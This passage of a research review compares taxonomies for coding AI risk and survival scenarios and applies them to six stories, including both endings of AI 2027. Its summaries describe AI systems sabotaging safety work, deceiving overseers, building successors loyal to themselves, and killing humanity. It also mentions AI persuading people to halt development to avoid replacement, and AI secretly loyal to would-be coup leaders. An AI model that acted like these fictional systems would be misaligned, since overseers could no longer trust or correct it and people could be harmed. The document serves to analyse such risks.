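| Accelerating Change | 20–40 years | Moderate, multipolar | Monopolisation | Structural change that institutions can't manage |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | 20–40 years | Unexpected, multipolar | Monopolisation | Misaligned goals in networks of AI systems |
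| Emergence | Under 20 years | Fast, centralised | Arms race | Power-seeking |

"Balancing Act", one of four futures described by Kilian and colleagues, doesn't have to end in catastrophe. Countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic, and the large AI companies lose their dominance. Conflicts break out sporadically and cyberattacks become more complex, while small groups of scientists look for a new approach to AI. Kilian and colleagues consider this future preferable to the other three, mainly because little happens in it. They don't describe how AI benefits anyone in this future.

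The method is weaker than the list of variables. An average of two likelihoods doesn't show how likely both things are to happen. If two independent events each have a 50% chance, the average is 50% but the chance of both is 25%. The clusters group pairs that participants scored similarly, but two developments can have similar scores without being related.

As a result, the four futures cover the possibilities unevenly. None of them includes cooperation as the value for race dynamics, although participants rated it more likely than an individual developer or a slow transition. The team's analysis of correlations between ratings may explain this, because it found two communities of values, one with fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and arrival within 20 years, and another with cooperation, strong governance and arrival after more than 40 years. The split may reflect how the world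 works, or it may reflect participants' habits of thought. Combinations that cross the two communities are good places to look for gaps. One example is a future in which AGI arrives within ten years and governments have already set up a strong international inspectorate.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ending instead of the conditions. They analyse a short argument for doom:

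1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Humanity survives only if at least one of the two premises is false, and each premise can fail in two main ways.

| Survival story | False premise | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 1 | Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful | Investment is huge, and AI may help to improve itself |
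| Cultural plateau | 1 | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone |
| Alignment | 2 | Extremely powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | People and AI systems compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | 2 | People reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity | Small risks accumulate over time |

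"Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival, including by helping terrorists. The AI systems in MISTER threaten humanity only in combination, so the coder needs a rule on whether to judge systems separately or together.

The stories face different kinds of difficulty, which is a good reason to code them separately. Some sceptics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human data to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these obstacles may matter for decades, but that their own question is about the next few thousand years.

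Alignment, in their sense, requires only that AI systems be indifferent to humanity. A system might care only about obscure mathematics, for example. But if a laboratory built a system that flew off into space and left everyone alone, its engineers would try again to build one they could use. This would continue until they built systems that had reasons to compete with people.

Oversight can be very good and still fail over such a long period. If AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Better AI may also improve safety techniques, but Cappelen and colleagues expect danger and safety to advance unevenly, with periods when a new capability appears before anyone can control it.

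They treat the four stories as successive layers of protection. Each story gets a chance only if the ones before it have failed. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are their chances of success on that condition, then

probability of destruction = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

If each layer has a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe, the overall risk of catastrophe is 6.25%. The risk rises to about 66% if each chance is 10% and falls to 0.01% if each is 90%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the last estimate unreasonably optimistic and conclude that the danger is significant, say at least 5%. These figures are illustrations, but fairly ordinary disagreements about the chance at each layer can change the result greatly.

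The order of the layers also affects how we read the categories. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, technical plateau accounts for 50% of all futures, cultural plateau for 25%, alignment for 12.5% and oversight for 6.25%. A coder who found few oversight stories in a collection couldn't conclude that writers think oversight unlikely to work, because most futures would be assigned to an earlier layer. The order also hides information, as it does in Critch and Russell's tree. A world that bans powerful AI is a cultural plateau whether or not its scientists had already solved alignment. Coding each of the four layers separately as "Yes", "No" or "Not stated" would keep this information.

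Some survival stories fit the categories badly. Several misaligned AI systems might hold one another in a permanent deadlock that keeps them from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues call this a limiting case of oversight, although no human oversees the systems. They treat a merger of people and AI as a special case of alignment, and also mention rescue by God, aliens or extraordinary luck. A coding scheme should give deadlock and merger their own values, because both are recognisable kinds of future.

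### A lasting ban on more powerful AI

Cultural plateau is a lasting social halt to AI progress. Cappelen and colleagues outline several ways it could come about. The version below combines the elements of the one they discuss at greatest length, which begins with an accident.

Companies and governments race to build more powerful AI. Some people warn that it could destroy humanity, but there is no global consensus, and anyone who stops would leave the rewards to a rival. Then an AI system causes a terrible accident. The system was clearly responsible, and no small correction would have prevented the accident, so the industry can't blame an operator or promise a quick repair. The accident convinces the major governments that the risks of further development outweigh the benefits. It also helps them agree by giving them an obvious capability to prohibit.

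Governments ban research into more powerful AI systems. Because large models need specialised chips that few factories can make, they monitor the chips and restrict what people can do with them. In time a taboo develops, like the one against human cloning. The ban holds for thousands of years, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.

The story has no date or death toll, and it doesn't specify who built the system or what the system was trying to do. Nor do Cappelen and colleagues describe everyday life after the ban. That would depend on what remains legal, for which they suggest three possibilities:

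- **A ban on more powerful AI:** people keep systems like today's, but the boundary is hard to define.
- **A ban on machine learning:** people lose the techniques behind almost all modern AI.
- **A ban on artificial computation:** governments outlaw programming languages, among other things.

The reason for the ban can also vary. Governments might act after a long public debate, and the abolition of chattel slavery is a possible precedent. AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps to avoid being replaced by improved versions. A ban could also follow a frightening near miss, or an accident that its supporters faked. Leaders might ban powerful AI because it threatens their own position. All of these count as cultural plateaus, but a ban that comes out of public debate could lead to a very different society from one that leaders impose to protect their power.

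In a companion story, a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the technique and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues use this story to argue that preventing an accident can have a hidden downside, since the accident might have led to a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing one saves lives immediately and may barely change the chance of a ban. They suggest that safety advocates also plan how to turn any accident that does occur into support for a ban. The two stories also give scenario coders a reason to record warning events separately from how people respond to them, since much depends on the response.

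The accident route has only modest historical support. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of passenger airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. Yet air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and neither has led to a general ban. Larger accidents would be more persuasive, but they are less likely. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that none of their precedents has shaped technology for a thousand years. A halt of a few decades is therefore much more plausible than a permanent one, so coders should record how long a ban lasts as well as whether there is one.

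### Control and wellbeing

Cappelen and colleagues' definition of survival can include futures that are unpleasant or in which people are no longer in charge. It excludes extinction, near-extinction and futures in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. But humanity still counts as surviving if AI systems have political control and leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The same future can therefore count as both an AI takeover and survival.

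Their variations on alignment include several futures that may not end in catastrophe. AI systems might run the world government and let people flourish, or confine humanity to something like a wildlife refuge. Humans might worship the systems and find meaning in serving them, or leave Earth to the machines and settle on Mars. People would remain in control if leaders banned powerful AI to protect their own authority, but ordinary citizens might gain little.

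These examples need separate variables for control and wellbeing. Globaia's *How It Could Go* uses the same two axes to map 26 possible futures. It names no individual author and gives no method for placing a future on either axis, so coders can use the axes but should assign the positions themselves. One option is to code control as "mostly human", "shared" or "mostly AI", and wellbeing as "better", "similar" or "worse" than at the start of the story. With these nine cells, stories of benevolent AI rule would no longer share a code with stories of human misery.

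### Missing methods and missing dates

The methods researchers use to study the future also influence which futures they describe. In their 2026 review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma and colleagues focus on expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. They mention scenario planning, simulations of interacting agents, and science fiction as useful complements, especially for thinking about sudden breaks from current trends. Quantitative methods handle such breaks poorly because they mostly project the past forward.

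Sarma and colleagues describe the infrastructure for forecasting AGI as immature. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on an event that hasn't happened, and independent teams have not systematically tried to reproduce the most influential models. They also consider the field's range of disciplines narrow, and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and specialists in complex systems, who might notice assumptions that current forecasters share. They consider it more useful to learn exactly where experts disagree than to push them towards a consensus.

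Coverage is also uneven because most of the methods forecast when a capability will first exist, and fewer address when people will use it widely or when it will change society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish these as three stages and warn that the gaps between them can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI could spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, but the stages may still come years apart. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

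Scenario coders should therefore record a date for each stage. Kilian and colleagues' arrival variable covers only the first stage. They use "diffusion" to mean who has the technology, while Sarma and colleagues use it to mean how quickly the technology transforms the economy. Calling the first "access" and the second "adoption" avoids confusion and makes it easier to spot scenarios in which capabilities advance quickly inside a laboratory while adoption stays slow. Some researchers find that combination particularly worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress.

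The review is a broad synthesis, not a systematic survey, and language models drafted most of its text under the direction of researchers who checked it, so its account of what is missing is best read as informed judgement. It still offers a helpful test of relevance, which is that planners should concentrate on futures that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those for which nobody has prepared adequately. By that standard, an unlikely future can be an important gap, just as governments plan for wars they don't expect.

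Sarma and colleagues also point to a 2025 paper by Matt Chessen and Swaptik Chowdhury that classifies AGI futures by variables such as takeoff speed and how centralised ownership is. Ownership would be a good addition to the variables for access, because a company can let everyone use its AI and still keep the profits.

### Making scenarios differ

Abdelwahed and colleagues try to make sets of scenarios more diverse by automating the work of a planning workshop. Their engine, Polyscene, needs a model of the subject that lists the actors, what each wants, and the events that can happen. The user chooses the drivers and the maximum number of events in a story. Polyscene then searches for sequences of events that are plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the user's concerns, and different from what the user expects.

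Many of these sequences end with the same combination of driver values. Abdelwahed and colleagues call a set of scenarios differentiated only if no two end with the same one. Polyscene therefore returns one scenario for each combination it can reach within the budget. It doesn't rank the results by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones.

In the Shell example, Polyscene with a budget of three events finds the two narratives that the simplified exercise already contained. A budget of four adds a narrative in which a war breaks out, the oil cartel splits, the United States resupplies its ally, and the American economy grows. This fills the cell for a region at war and a divided cartel. The cell for a united cartel at peace stays empty because the engine deliberately leaves out the expected outcome. Leaving it out makes sense when the aim is to challenge executives,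 but a map of whole futures should include it.

In a larger test, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs could end up at war or not, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The model could reach only eight of these within five events, and 11 within seven. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and each appears at the end of a scenario. But the researchers built the model after the wars had begun, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not an independent test. A similar model of shipping included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 but not the factory stoppages that followed attacks on shipping in the Red Sea.

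The two case studies are about wars and shipping routes, but scenario coders can apply the rule for differentiation to AI without the software. They choose the drivers, record their final values in each story, and count the distinct combinations. If the only driver is whether humans or AI systems make the most consequential decisions, the seven takeover stories that Clarke and Martin compared all have the same outcome. The four futures of Kilian and colleagues are more differentiated, with three distinct combinations of arrival, diffusion, race dynamics and region. "Accelerating Change" and "Shadow Intelligent Networks" match on all four.

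This count ignores how a story reaches its ending. If the only driver were whether a ban exists, a ban that follows an accident and a ban that follows a public debate would count as the same future. Coders can add the route as another driver when it matters. More fundamentally, Polyscene cannot produce an event that nobody put in the model. If the modeller never thought of AI companies sharing their profits with the public, Polyscene would not find a future in which they do, however large the budget.

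### Benefits, time and the condition of AI systems

The table compares what a coder could take from each source. The last column lists only what each of the four teams applied its own scheme to, because it is unclear whether anyone else has coded published scenarios with these schemes.

| Scheme | Benefits | Distribution | Governance | Time horizon | Condition of AI systems | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
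| Kilian and colleagues: 14 variables | No | Access to AI, but not to its gains | International rules and company coordination | Arrival of advanced AI | No | Expert ratings |
| Cappelen and colleagues: survival stories | No | No | Bans and oversight | Thousands of years | No | Their own outlines |
| Sarma and colleagues: three stages | Productivity, in the last stage | No | No | Three dates | No | Forecasts |
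| Abdelwahed and colleagues: Polyscene | If the user adds them | If the user adds it | If the user adds it | Number of events, not years | If the user adds it | Wars and shipping |

Benefits are the most obvious omission. Suppose that in two stories, several companies develop advanced AI by 2045 under moderate international rules. In one, every country gets cheap medicines and shorter working hours. In the other, the same inventions make a few thousand shareholders rich. The two could have identical codes on all 14 variables and count as the same survival story. A coder needs one variable for the kinds of benefit a story describes and another for who receives them.

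Coders also need a variable for the condition of the AI systems themselves. AI welfare is rare even in lists of risks, and none of these schemes has a value for it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest treating AI systems well and giving them rights, but only because this might make the systems more willing to live peacefully with people. Their taxonomy would still count a story as a success if humanity survived by forcing millions of suffering machines to work. Coders could record whether a story presents its AI systems as capable of suffering and, if so, how people treat them. Most stories would probably get "Not stated" on both, which would be worth knowing before describing a collection as covering the good futures.

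## Six scenarios coded with every scheme

The gaps in each scheme are easier to judge when one coder applies every scheme to the same few scenarios. The six scenarios below range from human extinction to a lasting ban on more powerful AI. Four are the inner-misaligned "Brain-in-a-box", "Production Web", MISTER and the lasting social halt (the cultural plateau after an AI accident). The other two are alternative endings of a much longer story.

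### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models, Agent-2, in February 2027. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes software better than any human. In September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and makes a year's worth of progress every week.

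Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. Researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. A whistleblower tells the press, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The story splits at the committee's 6–4 vote on whether to keep using Agent-4.

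In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of following OpenBrain's rules. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control. The United States and China build robot armies on the advice of their AI systems, then sign a peace treaty in 2029 under which both switch to a shared system, Consensus-1. The treaty is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

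In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to reassess. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the system down. They replace it with a weaker model whose reasoning they can read, and use it to develop aligned successors. The president transfers most of the computing power of five rival American companies to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The US and China agree to a treaty in 2028, but China's AI is misaligned and secretly betrays its government for a share of the resources in space. By 2030 an AI-assisted uprising has toppled the Chinese government, most people live comfortably, and countries are joining a world government under US control.

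Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the race ending, which they considered the most plausible continuation. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They prefer slowing down to racing but don't recommend either ending as a plan.

### Later revisions

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific ones are useful even when they are improbable.

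The team has mostly revised its dates. According to notes added to *AI 2027* in 2025, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI when it published the scenario, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030. A July 2025 update moved the forecast for that milestone a year and a half later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the team's estimates slightly earlier. These revisions don't change the codes below, because none of the eight columns records a date.

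They are also unsure about speed, and consider it plausible that the progress they describe in 2027 would take up to five times as long, or only a fifth of the time. A coder should record the speed in the plot but shouldn't conclude that the authors are confident of it.

Two later texts from the same group are best coded as new scenarios or proposals, not corrections. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind it, while the original put its rivals three to nine months behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement. The essay's six authors include Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both co-wrote the original story.

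### Rules for the codes

The coder bases Entity, Intent and Timing on the main danger in the story, even if people avert it, because the MIT repository classifies risks whether or not they happen. Intent is the intent of whatever causes the danger. Speed and misalignment describe the AI systems behind that danger. The remaining columns describe a harm, a takeover or a catastrophe, so they don't apply if the story doesn't contain one.

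"Other" means that the text gives the relevant information but no single named value fits, which is a narrower meaning than in the MIT repository. "Not codable" means that the text doesn't give that information or the variable doesn't apply.

An (S) marks a code that the text states, directly or through facts that leave little room for judgement, and an (I) marks one the coder has to infer. The codes for "Production Web" follow the version told by Critch and Russell. They assigned that story its TASRA type, Kasirzadeh wrote MISTER to illustrate accumulative risk, and the takeover grid already covers "Brain-in-a-box" and "Production Web". The other codes are new judgements, and another coder might disagree with some of them.

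| Scenario | Entity | Intent | Timing | TASRA type | Speed | Polarity | Misalignment | Decisive or accumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box (inner) | AI (S) | Intentional (I) | Not codable | Not codable | Fast (S) | Unipolar (S) | Inner (S) | Decisive (I) |
| Production Web | Other (I) | Unintentional (I) | Post-deployment (S) | Diffusion of responsibility (S) | Slow (I) | Multipolar (S) | Outer (I) | Accumulative (I) |
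| MISTER | Other (I) | Other (I) | Post-deployment (S) | Diffusion of responsibility (I) | Slow (I) | Not codable | Not codable | Accumulative (S) |
| Race ending | AI (S) | Intentional (S) | Post-deployment (S) | Worse than expected (I) | Fast (S) | Unipolar (I) | Other: both (I) | Decisive (I) |
| Slowdown ending | AI (S) | Intentional (S) | Pre-deployment (S) | Not codable | Fast (S) | Not codable | Other: both (I) | Not codable |
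| Lasting social halt | AI (S) | Unintentional (I) | Not codable | Not codable | Not codable | Not codable | Not codable | Not codable |

Of the 48 entries, 18 are stated, 17 are inferred and 13 are not codable. Almost half of the codes assigned (17 of 35) therefore depend on the coder's judgement.

### Reasons for some disputed codes

In MISTER, somebody orchestrates the cyberattack that starts the collapse, but nobody orchestrates the unemployment or the small errors in AI systems that make the collapse worse, so Entity and Intent are both "Other". The TASRA type is diffusion of responsibility because many organisations built the technology involved. A coder who considered only the cyberattack would choose one of the two weaponization types, but couldn't tell which, because the attacker is unknown. A coder could also reasonably refuse to code MISTER as a single risk, because Slattery and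 colleagues considered "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad to code, and MISTER includes that damage and other harms.

The misalignment in *AI 2027* is partly outer and partly inner. Agent-4's training objective is faulty because it rewards claims that merely look honest. Training also turns useful habits, such as gathering resources, into goals that the system pursues for their own sake. The takeover grid has no single value that covers both outer and inner misalignment.

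Polarity in the race ending depends on the date. In 2028 two powerful AI systems, one American and one Chinese, conspire against their owners. By 2030 Consensus-1 has no rival, so the story is unipolar when the killing happens.

"Production Web" has no single event that starts the collapse. The closest thing to a trigger is when the automated companies no longer need to satisfy people. Earlier in the story, people could have managed without these companies or closed them, so the scenario counts as accumulative under the counterfactual rule for triggers. Critch and Russell leave the ending open. In their best case, people shut the companies down and endure decades of economic hardship and possibly famine. In the worst case, they fight the companies or die out before they can organise a defence. The code describes the threatened catastrophe, which may not happen.

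The only basis for coding the lasting social halt as "Unintentional" is the word "accident". The takeover grid's speed variable cannot be coded for this scenario because it has no value for AI progress that stops.

### Who causes the harm in "Production Web"?

The entity can be coded as AI because the companies are fully automated by the time they do serious damage. Software makes their decisions, using objectives that it learned by imitating business leaders and that nobody can read. If the danger is the loss of farmland, water and air, these decisions cause it.

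One could code it as human because people choose to automate, under pressure from their competitors. The automated companies still have human boards, whose members are worried but can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

Critch and Russell summarise the story in four steps, which support both readings:

1. AI spreads because it is useful to people.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand control to AI gradually.
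3. People can't agree on when to slow down or stop.
4. The automated companies, which can now supply one another, have no commercial reason to protect people.

People are the main actors in the first three steps, but the harm comes in the fourth. Part of the disagreement is about the word "risk", which Kasirzadeh points out can mean an unwanted event or the cause of one. The entity is more naturally AI if the risk is the event (the loss of vital resources), and human if it is the cause (the decision to automate).

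"Other" fits "Production Web" better than "Human" or "AI" because it includes risks that arise from human–AI interaction. Neither competition between people nor software with crude objectives would have been enough on its own to produce this ending. The drawback is that "Production Web" now has the same Entity code as MISTER, which has an unidentified attacker and a much less orderly set of causes. Separate yes-or-no variables for human and AI decisions would give "Production Web" a "yes" on both, which would at least show that its code doesn't reflect missing information.

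Intent is easier to code for this story, but not certain. Nobody in the story wants to exhaust the atmosphere's oxygen, and the companies do so as a side effect of production. If their software predicts this result, it would fit the repository's definition of an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Coding it as "unintentional" follows how the repository's coders usually treated environmental side effects.

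### What did the makers of the "Brain-in-a-box" expect?

The takeover in "Brain-in-a-box" is "Intentional" from the system's side and presumably "Unintentional" from its makers' side. The table uses the system's side because the system is the entity that causes the harm.

Coding intent from the makers' side would change more than one row. "Brain-in-a-box" would become "AI, Unintentional, Not codable", the same codes as the lasting social halt. The repository's causal scheme would then not distinguish an AI takeover from a future in which people permanently prevent one. The race ending would become "AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment". If the coder also chose AI as the entity in "Production Web", that scenario would get the same codes as the race ending, and both would share a cell with ordinary products that malfunction after release.

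Recording the system's aims and its makers' expectations separately would avoid these matches, but it can't supply a TASRA type, which depends entirely on the makers. A single organisation trained the system, so the answer to the tree's first question is yes. The outline of the story doesn't say what that organisation expected, and different expectations lead to different types:

| What the makers expected | TASRA type |
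|---|---|
| A modest research tool | Bigger than expected |
| A system that would transform society safely | Worse than expected |
| A dangerous system that was worth building anyway | Willful indifference |

All three fit the plot. According to the outline, competition may have led the organisation to neglect safety, but an organisation can neglect safety because it sees no danger or because it accepts the danger. The type therefore cannot be coded.

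A longer text reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. In the race ending, OpenBrain expects a major impact, but its leaders make some quick changes to Agent-4, the warning signs disappear, and they convince themselves the danger has passed. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo confirms that the company thinks it has solved alignment when it hasn't, which supports the code "worse than expected".

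However, researchers have told the Oversight Committee that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover, and four of its ten members vote to slow down. To use the tree, the coder has to decide what "the creators" expect, as though they all had one opinion. If the coder follows the majority and takes its reassurances at face value, the type is "worse than expected". If some of the six members in the majority privately expected a substantial risk but feared China more, "willful indifference" would fit them better. In the story, the committee's vote is public, but its members' reasons mostly aren't.

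Consensus-1, the system that finally kills people, poses an even stranger problem because two other AI systems design it. Under the rule that the creators are whoever last adapted the technology, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart would be the creators, and both intend harm. But Critch and Russell designed their questions for people and institutions, and neither weaponization type describes AI systems that build a weapon for themselves. The table therefore treats OpenBrain as the creator, because it built the systems that Consensus-1 descends from.

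### Two endings with almost the same codes

The slowdown ending has a value in only five columns. Four match the race ending (AI, Intentional, Fast and "Other: both"), but timing differs. In the slowdown ending, people catch Agent-4 while only OpenBrain is using it, whereas in the race ending Consensus-1 kills people years after similar AI systems reached the public.

A reader who saw only the codes might mistake the slowdown ending, in which people settle the solar system, for a less detailed account of the race ending, in which humanity goes extinct. The codes are similar because both endings involve the same danger, and the schemes record that danger in much more detail than people's responses to it.

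A variable for living standards would not separate the endings on its own. In both, the economy booms in 2028, AI systems in government manage the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, and politicians become unusually generous to those who have lost out. The wording of the two passages is nearly identical except for the name of the AI system. In 2029, both endings have cures for many diseases and an end to poverty. A coder who recorded conditions in that year would code both outcomes as good, so outcome variables need either a date or a rule that the last period in the story counts.

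A variable for control would separate them earlier, but it would need more values than "human" and "AI". In the slowdown ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials holds control. The AI systems on both sides steer the treaty negotiations, and the people who run them are far above even the richest people in the new economy. A side note in the slowdown branch of AI 2027 describes how a few people could make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves and seize power, through a military coup or by manipulating elections. Nobody in the story does this, but if one committee member had succeeded, the main danger would have been coded "Human, Intentional", although almost everything before that point would be the same.

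Coders need to code each of the story's endings separately, because a single code for the whole text would hide the difference between survival and extinction. But the endings share everything up to the vote in October 2027, so they are not independent examples. Three of the six scenarios in the table are fast, and two of these come from the same text. Coders should record which scenarios share an origin, or the assumptions of one popular branching story could look more widespread than they are.

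### Residual codes and identical codes

The table below counts the entries for which a scheme offers no named value.

| Scheme | Entries | Other | Not codable | Share without a named value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | 18 | 3 | 2 | 28% |
| TASRA | 6 | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| Takeover grid | 18 | 2 | 6 | 44% |
| Decisive or accumulative | 6 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| All schemes | 48 | 5 | 13 | 38% |

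Six scenarios are too few to rank the schemes, especially since changing one code moves TASRA's share by 17 percentage points. The difference between kinds of scenario is clearer. "Brain-in-a-box", "Production Web", MISTER and the race ending lack a named value in 8 of 32 entries (25%), while the slowdown ending and the lasting social halt lack one in 10 of 16 (63%).

Missing information explains only some of this. "Brain-in-a-box" lacks a TASRA type because its outline is short, and a longer version could supply one. The slowdown ending comes from a detailed text, but it has no value for "decisive or accumulative" because the catastrophe never happens. Asking authors for fuller scenarios would help with the first problem, but the second requires new values or variables.

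No two scenarios have the same codes in all eight columns, but several match within a scheme:

- **TASRA:** "Production Web" and MISTER are both diffusion of responsibility.
- **Decisive or accumulative:** "Brain-in-a-box" matches the race ending, and "Production Web" matches MISTER.
- **MIT causal taxonomy:** No pair matches on all three variables, but "Brain-in-a-box" and both endings of *AI 2027* match on Entity and Intent.
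- **Takeover grid:** No pair matches completely, but "Brain-in-a-box" and the race ending would match if the coder had to choose between inner and outer misalignment for the latter and chose inner.

Across all eight columns, the race ending shares five codes with "Brain-in-a-box" and four with the slowdown ending. In both the race ending and "Brain-in-a-box", a single misaligned system takes over after a rapid advance. People have almost no chance to respond in "Brain-in-a-box", but in the race ending they have test results, a whistleblower, a vote and a Chinese offer to pause, and they fail to use any of them.

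"Production Web" and MISTER also have five matching codes, one of which is "Other". Yet life in "Production Web" improves in almost every country before the companies become dangerous, while MISTER describes years of unemployment, surveillance and mistrust. Governments trying to prevent "Production Web" would have to act during a boom that most voters enjoy, whereas people in MISTER already know that something is wrong.

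### What each scheme records

The next table covers all the main schemes, including those not among the eight columns. "Yes" means the scheme has a variable for the dimension, "Partly" means some of the scheme's values depend on the dimension, and "No" means the scheme doesn't record it. The takeover column includes the six additional variables as well as the three in the grid.

| Dimension | MIT causes | MIT harms | TASRA | Takeover variables | DeepMind axes | Decisive or accumulative | Kilian and colleagues | Survival stories |
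|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Intent | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Speed | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Number of systems | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Responsibility | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Reversibility | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
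| Severity | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Time horizon | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Government response | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Distribution of benefits | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Treatment of AI systems | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The MIT causal taxonomy has "No" for time horizon because its Timing variable records a phase in a system's life, not a year. TASRA has "Partly" for the number of systems because it covers a related question, whether the creators form one group. The decisive and accumulative hypotheses both describe permanent catastrophes, so neither reversibility nor severity varies between them. The survival stories distinguish survival from destruction, but not a comfortable life from a miserable one.

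No scheme has a full variable for severity, the distribution of benefits or the treatment of AI systems. Severity would be the easiest to add, because Stix and colleagues have built a classification around it. They designed it for loss of control, so it would need to be extended to other disasters.

The texts often contain the information that the schemes leave out. Four of the six scenarios describe who benefits from AI:

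- In "Production Web", goods become cheaper and many workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.
- In MISTER, the richest 0.1% own most of the world's wealth.
- In the race ending, people receive a luxurious basic income until Consensus-1 kills them.
- In the slowdown ending, everyone has enough, but inequality soars.

The MIT harms taxonomy could record the inequality in MISTER and in the slowdown ending. It has no category for the basic income, because this is a benefit and the taxonomy lists harms.

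All of the six texts except "Brain-in-a-box" also include some government response. Auditors in "Production Web" can't follow the companies' records, and governments in MISTER are too busy with domestic matters to cooperate. The US government in the race ending rejects a pause when it believes it is winning. In the slowdown ending it takes partial control of the industry, and in the lasting social halt governments ban further development. Kilian and colleagues' variable for the strength of international governance would distinguish some of these cases, but it wouldn't separate governments that can't act from those that choose not to.

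Time horizons vary even more widely. *AI 2027* describes events month by month and looks ahead as far as 2035. MISTER takes place in 2040, "Production Web" begins "someday", and the social halt lasts for thousands of years. These differences make the endings hard to compare. The slowdown ending stops only a few years after superintelligence arrives, but *AI 2027* forecasts much more dramatic changes by about 2035. A future that looks safe in 2030 could still go wrong within the horizon that Cappelen and colleagues use.

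There is less information about how AI systems are treated. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it doesn't matter for their story whether the systems are sentient. Researchers in the story nevertheless erase one AI system's memory and repeat the same test on it, and they interrogate isolated copies of another before shutting it down. In the slowdown ending, society has to decide collectively on the rights and welfare of digital minds, among other questions, but the story doesn't say what it decides. A coder should record that the question is raised and left unanswered. If the systems can suffer, the decision could affect far more minds than there are people in the story.

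## Combining the schemes and reading the empty cells

Every scheme records something that the others leave out, so an obvious next step is to use several at once. Multiplying the 27 cells of the MIT causal taxonomy by the six TASRA types, the eight takeover cells and the two values "decisive" and "accumulative" gives

27 × 6 × 8 × 2 = 2,592 cells.

Sixty scenarios would be a large collection for this subject, but they could fill at most 60 of these cells, or 2.3%. They would probably fill fewer, because a scenario needs a value on every variable to belong in a cell. Of the six scenarios coded with every scheme, only "Production Web" has a value on every variable.

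### Building one scheme from several

Combining the schemes also produces contradictory cells. TASRA and the MIT taxonomy both record whether people meant to cause harm, so the MIT code "Human, Unintentional" contradicts either of TASRA's weaponization types. Of the 2,592 cells, 96 contain this kind of contradiction. A single variable for what people foresaw and wanted can replace both measures of intent.

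Coders should look for such duplicates by comparing definitions, because patterns in a small collection can mislead them. In the four of six scenarios that have a value for both speed and "decisive or accumulative", the fast ones are all decisive and the slow ones are all accumulative, so the two variables look interchangeable. But "Soft takeoff" is slow and counts as decisive under the counterfactual rule for triggers.

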